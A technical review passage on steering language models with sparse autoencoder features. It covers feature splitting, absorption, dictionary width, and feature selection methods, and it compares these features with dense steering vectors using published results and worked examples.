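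The judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was statistically significant in five of the seven SAE designs and largest in BatchTopK, at 5.9 points. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the dominant features scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The overall gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fired equally often.

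A gap of 2.3 points is small, and 35% of the SAEs showed no deficit. Dominance measures activation, which can be a poor guide to influence on the output, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. For steering, the result matters mainly when interpreting side effects, because features that are active almost everywhere, like the one that rose by 4.58, can account for much of the measured change and tend to be harder to describe.

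Zhang and Wang also found features with different triggers and nearly the same effect. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. The cosine similarity is 0.21 between their encoder directions and 0.74 between their decoder directions. Zhang and Wang scaled the decoder directions to the same length and added each to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The logit of the word "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other, and the logit changes from the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.94. A user who chose between these features by their labels would wrongly expect them to have very different effects.

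### Features for a single word

A feature that fires on only one word and its variants should be the most likely to have an effect that matches its trigger, because its meaning is hardly in dispute. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features one at a time wherever they were active. They compared the resulting change in the logit of the feature's own word with the change from removing other features of similar strength.

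In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one SAE, removing a single-word feature lowered its word's logit more than removing the other single-word features did. These features therefore usually support the word they detect, but often only weakly. For ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, which lowers the word's odds by about 6% against a word whose logit stays the same. For numbers, it fell by 0.52, which lowers those odds by about 41%.

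The kind of effect also depended on the feature's layer. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered its word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Removing an early feature disrupted the layers after it 7 to 16 times as much as removing a late one. Early features therefore have more opportunity to cause indirect effects, which fits the layer pattern in the input and output scores.

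The effect also depended on which SAE the feature came from. With the Llama Scope SAEs, removing a feature left the word's rank in that layer within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features, so other features seem to supply much of the same information. With Gemma Scope on the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. The different language models could explain this difference, but Cho and colleagues also found a gap within one model, Gemma-3-1B, where the figure was 91% for Gemma Scope features and 68% for BatchTopK features. Testing one SAE's feature for a word therefore doesn't show how another SAE's feature for the same word will behave.

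Cho and colleagues' design can show that a feature has a matching effect, but not that this is its only effect, because their main measure tracks one word's logit. It also measures how likely that word is to come next immediately after the model has read it. A feature for "primary" may mainly raise the probability of "school", so "primary" is probably the wrong word to track.

### Partly random dictionaries

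A successful edit could still be evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts restricted to random values. If edits work because of the learned directions, these SAEs should do much worse.

The editing task again used facts about cities. The researchers encoded "Paris" with the SAE, replaced selected feature values with those for "Tokyo", and decoded the result. A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so it includes one kind of side effect. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

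| SAE | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.63 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.57–0.62 |

The SAE that matched full training was only partly random. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. At that limit, a direction has turned 37 degrees, and 36% of its squared length comes from learning. SAEs with completely frozen decoders scored clearly lower, so learning the directions helped.

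A judge using automatic descriptions of the features also predicted whether a feature would fire almost as accurately for the partly random SAE (88%) as for the trained one (90%). Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as real concepts do, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, even though they explained 71% of the variance.

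The editing results are only weak evidence about steering with a single feature. The editing test trains a mask to select which features to swap. With more than 70,000 features available, directions that are individually meaningless can combine to produce a useful edit. A random direction that works in such a group would probably be useless as a steering vector.

### Dense vectors under the same tests

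Researchers have run only some of these tests on dense vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) ran the closest one in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They computed mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. On each of 500 new questions per behavior, they measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that showed the behavior relative to the one that did not.

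On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but on about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. Vectors worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. When the differences point in different directions, their average may be close to few of them.

Changing the prompts used to compute the vector didn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt and got vectors for the same behavior with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their effects had similar averages and similar variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding worked examples to the prompts didn't meaningfully help either.

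A dense vector's effect also depends on context and can reverse. We can't tell from these two studies whether features or dense vectors are more consistent, because Braun and colleagues measured the difference between two logits, while Hoang and colleagues compared changes across the whole vocabulary. A vector could favor the right answer in every prompt and still affect the other words differently each time.

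Other work on dense vectors covers parts of the question. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), dense vectors work best when the logit lens shows them favoring the target word. Across five models, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well different concepts could be steered. Promoting the right words therefore seems to matter for dense vectors much as it does for features. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors learned by gradient descent in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering at most of the layers caused a similar shift in the final layer when averaged over contexts, but this average could hide large differences between contexts.

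A simple experiment could compare the two directly. Researchers could add a feature's decoder direction and a dense vector for the same concept to the same prompts, at strengths that produce the concept equally often, and measure how consistent each one's logit changes are across prompts. No published study seems to have done this. A dense vector learned by gradient descent might produce the intended effect more consistently, because it is trained on many prompts, but its side effects could still vary between prompts.

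## How do feature splitting, absorption and dictionary width limit precision?

Even if later layers responded to a feature's direction in the same way in every prompt, the direction could represent something narrower than the intended concept, or two concepts at once. How often this happens depends on the dictionary's width and on how many features can be active at a time, because both affect which directions minimize the training loss.

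### Splitting

Suppose a small SAE has one feature that fires on every punctuation mark. A wider SAE trained on the same activations may have separate features for commas, periods and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. The wider dictionary still contains the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that a comma is also a punctuation mark, so the comma feature's decoder direction contains the direction for punctuation.

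This makes each piece a poor tool for steering toward the general concept. Let p be the punctuation direction, and let c, d and q be the directions for whatever is peculiar to commas, periods and question marks, all of length 1 and at right angles. The three decoder directions are then proportional to p + c, p + d and p + q. A user who wants more punctuation of every kind and steers with the comma feature pushes equally along p and c, and probably gets too many commas. Adding all three features gives

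(p + c) + (p + d) + (p + q) = 3p + c + d + q

The squared length of this sum is 9 + 3 = 12, and 9 of that, or 75%, lies along p. With ten such pieces, the share would be 91%. Someone who can find the pieces can therefore approximately rebuild the general direction by adding them.

Splitting can also be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Both were easy to find, and for some purposes two narrower features are more useful than a single one.

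Unrelated concepts can merge into one feature for a similar reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of colored shapes. With three colors and three shapes, a small SAE might have six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one has to be active at a time. Steering with its "blue square" feature to make things blue would also produce squares.

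Leask and colleagues looked for such mixtures in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. The second SAE broke down a feature for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Steering with the Einstein feature at ten times its normal maximum would also push the model toward Germany.

### Why absorption lowers the training loss

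Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature remains and looks intact. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue" because each name had its own feature.

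An example with two concepts shows why training favors this. Let w₁ and w₂ be orthogonal unit vectors, where w₁ is the direction for female words and w₂ is the direction for what is specific to Lily. Lily is always female, so w₂ never occurs without w₁. The activation is 0 with probability 0.7, w₁ with probability 0.2 (another female word) and w₁ + w₂ with probability 0.1 (Lily).

The SAE has two features, A and B. In the clean solution, their decoder directions are w₁ and w₂, respectively. In the absorbed solution, A keeps w₁ but does not activate for Lily, and B has the direction w₁ + w₂.

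| Activation | Probability | Active features, clean | Active features, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | none | none |
| w₁ | 0.2 | A | A |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.1 | A and B | B |
| Average number active | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbed one uses a quarter fewer active features. An ordinary encoder can produce the absorbed solution. If A's encoder direction is w₁ − w₂, its input is 1 for other female words and 1 − 1 = 0 for Lily, so A is active for every female word except Lily, which B represents instead.

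The saving doesn't depend on counting active features. Under the penalty described at the start, which multiplies each activation by the length of the decoder direction, the clean solution costs 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 and the absorbed one costs 0.2 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.34. Chanin and colleagues also proved that partial absorption pays. If B takes over a fraction δ of w₁, the sum of the two activations is, on average,

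0.1 × (2 − δ) + 0.2

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. (Their penalty ignores the length of the decoder directions.) Gradient descent can reach full absorption by small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a narrow concept occurred only with a more general one, absorption appeared, but the two independent concepts were unaffected. When the narrow concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was weaker, and the general feature still fired alongside the narrow one, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.

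### What absorption does to steering

Feature B's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, is (w₁ + w₂)/√2, so steering with strength α adds 0.71α along both w₁ and w₂. Steering toward "Lily" with this feature therefore also steers equally toward female words, and a user who wants a story about Lily and her brother might get one about Lily and her sister.

A dense vector does slightly better here, even with careless examples. Texts without Lily contain w₁ in two cases out of nine, so the mean difference between Lily texts and all others is

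(w₁ + w₂) − 0.22·w₁ = w₂ + 0.78·w₁

About 38% of the mean difference's squared length is off target, compared with 50% for the feature. If the comparison texts all contain other female names, the mean difference is exactly w₂. A user of the dictionary could also get w₂ by subtracting A's decoder direction from B's at the right scale, but only after discovering that B had absorbed A's concept.

The general feature's decoder direction is still w₁, so adding it causes no impurity in this example. But interventions that depend on its activation go wrong for Lily. Fixing A at 3 changes an ordinary female word from w₁ to 3w₁. For Lily, A is 0 even though w₁ is present, so the same setting adds 3w₁ and gives 4w₁ + w₂. Setting A to zero removes w₁ from the other words but leaves it in place for Lily.

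Absorption in real models can be much milder than in the two-concept example. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for an initial S, compared with 0.71 in the two-concept example.

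Even so, this small component affected the model's answers. The "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the general S feature, so it supplies about as much of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's ability to give the word's first letter fell far more than when they removed any other feature. When they first deleted the component along the probe direction, removing the rest of the feature had almost no effect. In steering, with a cosine of 0.12, adding a vector of length 10 along this feature moves the residual stream by 1.2 toward words starting with S. Most users would not notice that, though an equally small component along a refusal direction might matter more.

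### How common absorption is

Absorption rates have been measured almost entirely on first-letter features, because a word's first letter is easy to check. Chanin and colleagues consider only words whose first letter a probe identifies correctly. They count absorption when none of the letter's own features activate and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This probably underestimates the problem, since it misses cases where several other features together represent the letter or the letter's own feature activates weakly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity.

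Sparsity can have a large effect on absorption. Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 49% for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 19% for an SAE of the same design, width and layer but with about 100 active features. Both SAEs were trained on text from the Pile dataset. The rate also varies between language models. With 100 active features at layer 20, Jin and colleagues measured 14.7% in Llama-3-8B and 0.7% in Qwen3-8B.

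However, allowing more active features can lower precision. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in very sparse SAEs rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Those in less sparse SAEs caught more of the right words but also fired on more wrong ones, and no SAE matched the probe.

It isn't known how well these rates apply to the concepts people steer with. Spelling is an ideal case for absorption because every word has a first letter. Politeness or refusal may not divide as neatly into special cases.

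### The width dilemma

A narrow dictionary avoids some of these problems but may lack the concept altogether. Leask and colleagues tested what extra width adds by moving features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and was now adding it twice. Across eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, they found both kinds of feature in the larger dictionaries.

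According to Bussmann and colleagues' account of this work, when a dictionary's width doubles, only a third of the features in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. Going from 1,000 features to 2,000 would then add about 667 new concepts, and the other 1,333 features would cover roughly what the original 1,000 did, divided more finely. Doubling the width therefore also breaks up some concepts that a user may already have been steering with.

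In theory, the returns from widening the dictionary could be far worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, considered concepts whose values form a continuous shape, as the days of the week seem to form a circle in GPT-2. They trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as more features, up to several dozen, divided the circle into smaller arcs. With 24 evenly spaced features, neighboring directions are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97, so they would steer almost identically despite having different labels.

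In a simulation where one very common concept behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million features had features for only 3 million concepts, because most of the features subdivided the common one. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs do this. When they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, further subdivision soon did little to reduce the loss.

The best dictionary width depends on the concept. A small dictionary may suit "punctuation", while a particular chemical element may need a large one, since Templeton and colleagues found features for some elements only in their larger SAEs. Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. With a dense vector, the choice of examples determines how general the direction is. Comparing texts with and without punctuation gives a general direction, while comparing commas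 with other marks gives a narrow one.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose noted in 2025 that SAEs of the same width can also learn different features when trained on the same data from different random starting points. This matters for steering because two features that fire on nearly the same tokens can differ in their wider effects, as Bricken and colleagues' two Arabic features did.

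Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to build a stable core of features. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features, scored its most general features by their influence on the model's next-token predictions, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score. They then trained a new SAE around that set and repeated the process. They ran seven rounds, and 197 features were chosen in both of the last two.

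More than those 197 features may be reproducible, because the procedure considered only the most general group and favored influential features. It also kept only the encoder directions from round to round, and each new SAE learned its decoder directions from scratch. The core's encoder directions are therefore stable, but feature steering uses the decoder directions, which could still change each time.

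A mean-difference vector has no random starting point, so the same examples always give the same vector. But different examples can change it greatly, as Braun and colleagues found when they varied the prompts.

### Putting the pieces back together

If splitting scatters a concept across several similar features, steering with the whole group should work better than steering with just one of them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They started with existing methods that score every feature using two contrasting sets of texts, then steer with the top-scoring features, often a hundred or more at once. One method scores features by how much their average activation differs between the two sets. Another, SpARE, uses mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the model's behavior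 from a feature's activation.

Their addition, NIFS, uses the same number of features but gives some of the places to neighbors of the high-scoring core features. For each core feature, it adds the features with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool of candidates, even if their own scores are lower. It then multiplies each neighbor's strength by its cosine similarity to the closest core feature, so less similar neighbors contribute less.

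They tested four scoring methods, with and without neighbors, on three tasks: making text positive or negative, making it less toxic, and resolving conflicts between what a model remembers and what its prompt states. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, adding neighbors raised the average success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. In Gemma-3-12B, it helped in 11 of 12. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B:

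| Method | Sentiment success | Sentiment fluency | Detoxification success | Detoxification fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 4.43 | 62.8% | 3.92 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 45.0% | 4.37 | 67.9% | 3.92 |
| Linear probe | 47.6% | 4.30 | 71.4% | 3.80 |
| Features, by mean difference | 59.7% | 3.98 | 80.8% | 3.83 |
| The same with neighbors | 62.7% | 3.95 | 85.3% | 3.84 |
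| Features, by SpARE | 65.6% | 4.26 | 76.6% | 3.81 |
| The same with neighbors | 66.9% | 4.26 | 77.8% | 3.83 |

Adding neighbors improved success slightly and hardly changed fluency. The larger gap in the table is between groups of features and dense vectors. On sentiment, SpARE with neighbors improved success by 28.8 points and reduced fluency by 0.17, whereas contrastive activation addition improved success by 6.8 points and reduced fluency by 0.06. That is a good result for features, although the methods weren't compared at equal success. The dense vector also did slightly better than every group of features on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B. Liu and colleagues measured only one side effect, fluency, and their score is based on short sequences of words, which can't show whether the model lost knowledge or stopped following instructions.

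It's less clear that NIFS works by reassembling split concepts. In a control on detoxification in Gemma-2-2B, the same core features did 2 to 6 points better with similar neighbors than with randomly chosen candidates, so similarity helps. But many of the neighbors look unrelated. A core feature for medical test results had a neighbor for punctuation marks (cosine similarity 0.44). A core feature for frustration and anger had a much more plausible neighbor, for profanity and strong negative emotions, but their similarity was only 0.20. Since NIFS weights neighbors by similarity, it would give the punctuation feature more than twice the weight of the profanity feature, other things being equal.

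Using more features indiscriminately doesn't work either. In the same control experiment, selecting ten times as many features lowered success by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

### SAEs designed to prevent absorption

Other researchers change how the SAE is trained. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations using only the features it contains. Their main experiment uses five dictionaries, ranging from the first 2,048 features to all 65,536.

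In the two-concept example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains A but not B. If A fires on Lily, the smallest dictionary reconstructs w₁ and misses w₂, for a squared error of 1. If B has absorbed that case, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. Absorption still means one fewer active feature in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

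With about 40 active features per token, the absorption rate fell from 49% to 5%, and the average number of features per first letter fell from three to one. However, the SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over many texts together. In ten texts with the example's proportions, seven contain neither concept, two contain only w₁ and one contains w₁ + w₂. If the decoder directions have length 1, the ordinary penalty totals 4 for the clean solution and 3.41 for the absorbed one. C²R instead squares each feature's activations, adds them up over the texts and takes the square root. This gives √3 + 1 = 2.73 for the clean solution and √2 + √2 = 2.83 for the absorbed one, so the clean solution now has the lower penalty. C²R also multiplies the result by the squared cosine between the two decoder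 directions, so features at right angles incur no extra penalty.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE by assigning many features a parent and letting them fire only when the parent does. A general feature therefore can't switch off completely when one of its children fires. In GPT-2 Small, absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs. The paper also shows that firing together isn't enough to make two features parent and child. In one of its trees, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The experiments cover reconstruction, interpretability and the quality of the hierarchy, but not steering.

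Bussmann and colleagues and Jin and colleagues came closer to measuring side effects, with two tests that remove features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as using gender to guess a person's profession, and checks whether removing the gender features makes it more accurate. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one category and checks whether probes for other categories still work. Jin and colleagues' results for SAEs with 100 active features include OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder directions:

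| SAE | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.117 | 0.037 |

The SAEs with less absorption scored higher on both tests, where higher is better. This is the best available sign that reducing absorption makes interventions more selective. But the tests apply classifiers to the model's activations, not its generated text, and they remove features instead of adding a large multiple of a decoder direction.

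Two other results suggest that the benefit may be limited. Jin and colleagues ran RAVEL, which tests edits to single facts, much as Korznikov and colleagues did with Paris and Tokyo. C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds, but its RAVEL score was only comparable to the ordinary BatchTopK SAE's. Hoang and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE had hardly any features with a single consistent effect.

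## Does better feature selection close the gap?

Choosing features by their effect on the model's output, rather than by what activates them, multiplies their average AxBench score by about 1.2 to 1.9. That is probably enough to match mean-difference vectors, but not ReFT-r1, the dense vector trained for steering. The gain seems to come mainly from the concept appearing more often in the output. There is little evidence that well-chosen features do less damage than a dense vector with the same steering effect.

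### Dropping features that hardly steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov tried a simple filter on AxBench based on their output score, which is high when amplifying a feature promotes the words its decoder direction favors. For AxBench's 500 concepts at each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they dropped every concept whose feature scored below a threshold and averaged the steering scores of the rest. The filter needs no examples of the concept. Scoring one feature takes about six seconds on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day.

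The table shows their results beside the original AxBench scores. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| All features, re-run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| All features, original | 0.191 | 0.140 |
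| Mean difference, original | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original | 0.602 | 0.580 |

With the strictest filter, features scored higher than mean-difference vectors at both layers and higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31. At layer 20, features reached 86.7% of ReFT-r1's score and 90.7% of LoRA's. Arad and colleagues describe the 90.7% as a share of the best method's performance, but ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA at that layer.

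The larger problem is that the comparison uses new scores for the features but old ones for all the other methods. Before any filtering, the re-run alone raised the features' score by half at layer 20 and to 2.8 times the original at layer 31. The filter accounts for about 70% of the total improvement at layer 20 but only about a quarter at layer 31, and the re-run accounts for the rest.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the re-run scored higher because they drew different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini, and matched the instructions to the type of concept, for example by pairing a mathematical concept with a math problem. This matching should make the concept easier to work into the answer.

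Their way of averaging matters too. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each reply and then average over replies. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five replies first and then take the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower score and usually gives a higher one. Suppose half of a feature's replies express the concept but ignore the instruction, and the other half follow the instruction without the concept, all in fluent English. The original method gives 0, because every reply has a zero on one rating. The new method averages the ratings to 1, 1 and 2 and gives

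3 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.2

even though none of the replies is what the user wanted. ReFT-r1 would have to gain only 17% from all these changes to draw level with the filtered features at layer 31. The unfiltered features gained 176%.

Some of the damage in Arad and colleagues' steered text could come from reconstruction error. According to their formula, they passed the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers without restoring what the SAE had missed. Bhalla and colleagues did the same.

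### Which concepts the filter removes

The filter also changes which concepts go into the features' average. If every method scored 0.6 on half of the concepts and 0.1 on the other half, each would average 0.35. Dropping the harder half for features only would raise their average to 0.6, even though they steer no better than the other methods. In Arad and colleagues' random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 was enough to remove about 60% of the features.

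The concepts that survive the filter are probably easier for dense vectors too. A feature can get a high output score only if it promotes particular words, so "hair" can pass easily, while "a formal tone" may not. A fair comparison would average ReFT-r1 and mean-difference scores over the same surviving concepts. If the feature for a formal tone fails the filter, a user has no feature to steer with, but can still compute a dense vector from formal and informal texts.

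Arad and colleagues had first tested the filter without a judge. They steered short continuations of 50 neutral openings and counted words that were among the 20 tokens each feature's decoder direction promotes most. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average from 0.5–0.6 per continuation to 1.1–1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Output scores are higher in later layers, but this does not fully explain the increase, because the filter also raised the average among late-layer features alone, from about 0.8 to 1.1–1.4.

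This test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same list of words. A model can also produce those words in bad text. For example, one feature for activism had an output score of 0.142, which passes the strictest AxBench threshold. At the strength chosen as best for that feature, the model wrote one ungrammatical sentence that used the word "movement" four times.

### A re-test under equal conditions

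Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, give better evidence about the filter because they scored selected and unselected features the same way. They trained 90 SAEs on one middle layer from each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they steered with 100 automatically described features under AxBench's rules, including scoring each reply with a harmonic mean.

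The study compared several ways of choosing features. The interpretability row gives the average result, across the five designs, for the 10% of features whose descriptions best predicted when they fire.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Most interpretable tenth | 0.087 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
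| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by output score multiplied the average by 1.7 to 1.8, close to the factor of 1.9 that the strictest filter achieved at layer 20 in Arad and colleagues' re-run. So the filter does find features that steer better, and its benefit doesn't depend on one judge or one way of averaging. But 0.255 is lower than the 0.322 that mean-difference vectors scored on the same model and layer in the original AxBench. That comparison is rough because the concepts differ. Many of the concepts Wang and colleagues used came from SAEs trained on a corpus with a lot of research papers, and a concept like the performance of optical communication systems seems hard to work into an answer to an ordinary request for advice.

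Their own criterion, token confidence, looks only at how sure the model is of its next word. They amplify a feature tenfold after a neutral prompt and compute

ΔC = −log p(top token, steered) + log p(top token, unsteered)

If the most likely token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its negative log falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so ΔC is −1.39. A negative ΔC means the model became more certain. The selection method keeps features that cause large changes in either direction, whatever their labels.

 

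The criterion could favor harmful features, because steering that disrupts the model's representation of the prompt also makes its next-word prediction less certain, which produces a large ΔC. Wang and colleagues also tried several sets of high-ranking features for each SAE and kept the set that steered best, which inflates the result. If 15% of features scored 1 and the rest scored 0, a random feature would average 0.15, but the best of five random features would average 0.56. Their sets overlapped and could contain many features, so the actual bias should be smaller.

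Their headline improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score is the percentage-point difference between two average gains over unselected features, 127.6% and 75.1%. Relative to the output-score results themselves, the average improvement is about 30%.

### Interpretable features don't steer much better

Wang and colleagues' main question was whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. Their interpretability score comes from a language model that reads a feature's description and predicts which of 14 new passages activate the feature. They then compared the 90 SAEs in pairs using Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

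τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Across all pairs of SAEs, τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When features were selected by token confidence, τ fell to 0.08, or about 54% of pairs, which is not distinguishable from chance.

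Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards reconstruction and sparsity but not control over the output. The labels may also contribute. One Gemma-2-2B feature for the symbol π had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. A vaguer feature, for "words related to actions or processes in various contexts," had an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Almost any reply contains words for actions, so a judge could find this concept in text that steering had hardly changed, and AxBench doesn't correct for this by subtracting the score of an unsteered reply. A specific, accurate label can therefore put a feature at a disadvantage, which might explain some of the drop among the most interpretable features.

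A feature can also have a high steering score and still produce bad text. A Qwen feature for numerical comparisons scored 1.02, but when the researchers steered with it after "I heard that", the model produced a garbled sentence that equated 2,000 feet with 2,500 meters and then with a mile.

Selecting features by correlation with an outcome has a related weakness, because the correlation may not match the effect of steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the ten features per task with the largest coefficients, which measure how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome among comparable prompts. It then steered slightly in both directions along each one. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. Depending on the set of results, 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign, meaning that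 strengthening the feature reduced the outcome it seemed to promote.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen got good results from a method that relies mainly on what activates a feature. Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, they used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users had tagged each post with its topics. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which a feature fired, and counted the feature as detecting a tag when that share passed a threshold. They then scored every match between a feature and a tag:

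match = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature detects, FN the number of tagged posts that it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts on which it goes off. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. The calibrated version sets

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a constant, which they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10.

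Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Feature A detects 80 of them but flags 100 untagged posts. Feature B detects only 40 but flags just 2 untagged posts. Their ordinary F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.57 and 0.56, but their calibrated scores are 0.13 and 0.50, so the method ranks the more exclusive feature much higher. It also favors high thresholds, at which a passing mention of baseball in an untagged post no longer counts as a detection.

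Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches. They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by fixing each feature's activation, and they added back the SAE's reconstruction error. For several forums, the scores were about level with AxBench's LoRA reference of roughly 0.6. Scores also improved at layer 17, which is the cleaner test because they had tuned the method on seven of the forums at layer 32.

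Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature and described this as a change from AxBench. But AxBench had already chosen it separately for each concept, so this can't explain the improvement. Using more instructions might explain a little of it. Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 replies at a time to choose a strength, while AxBench used five, so they were less likely to choose a poor one by chance.

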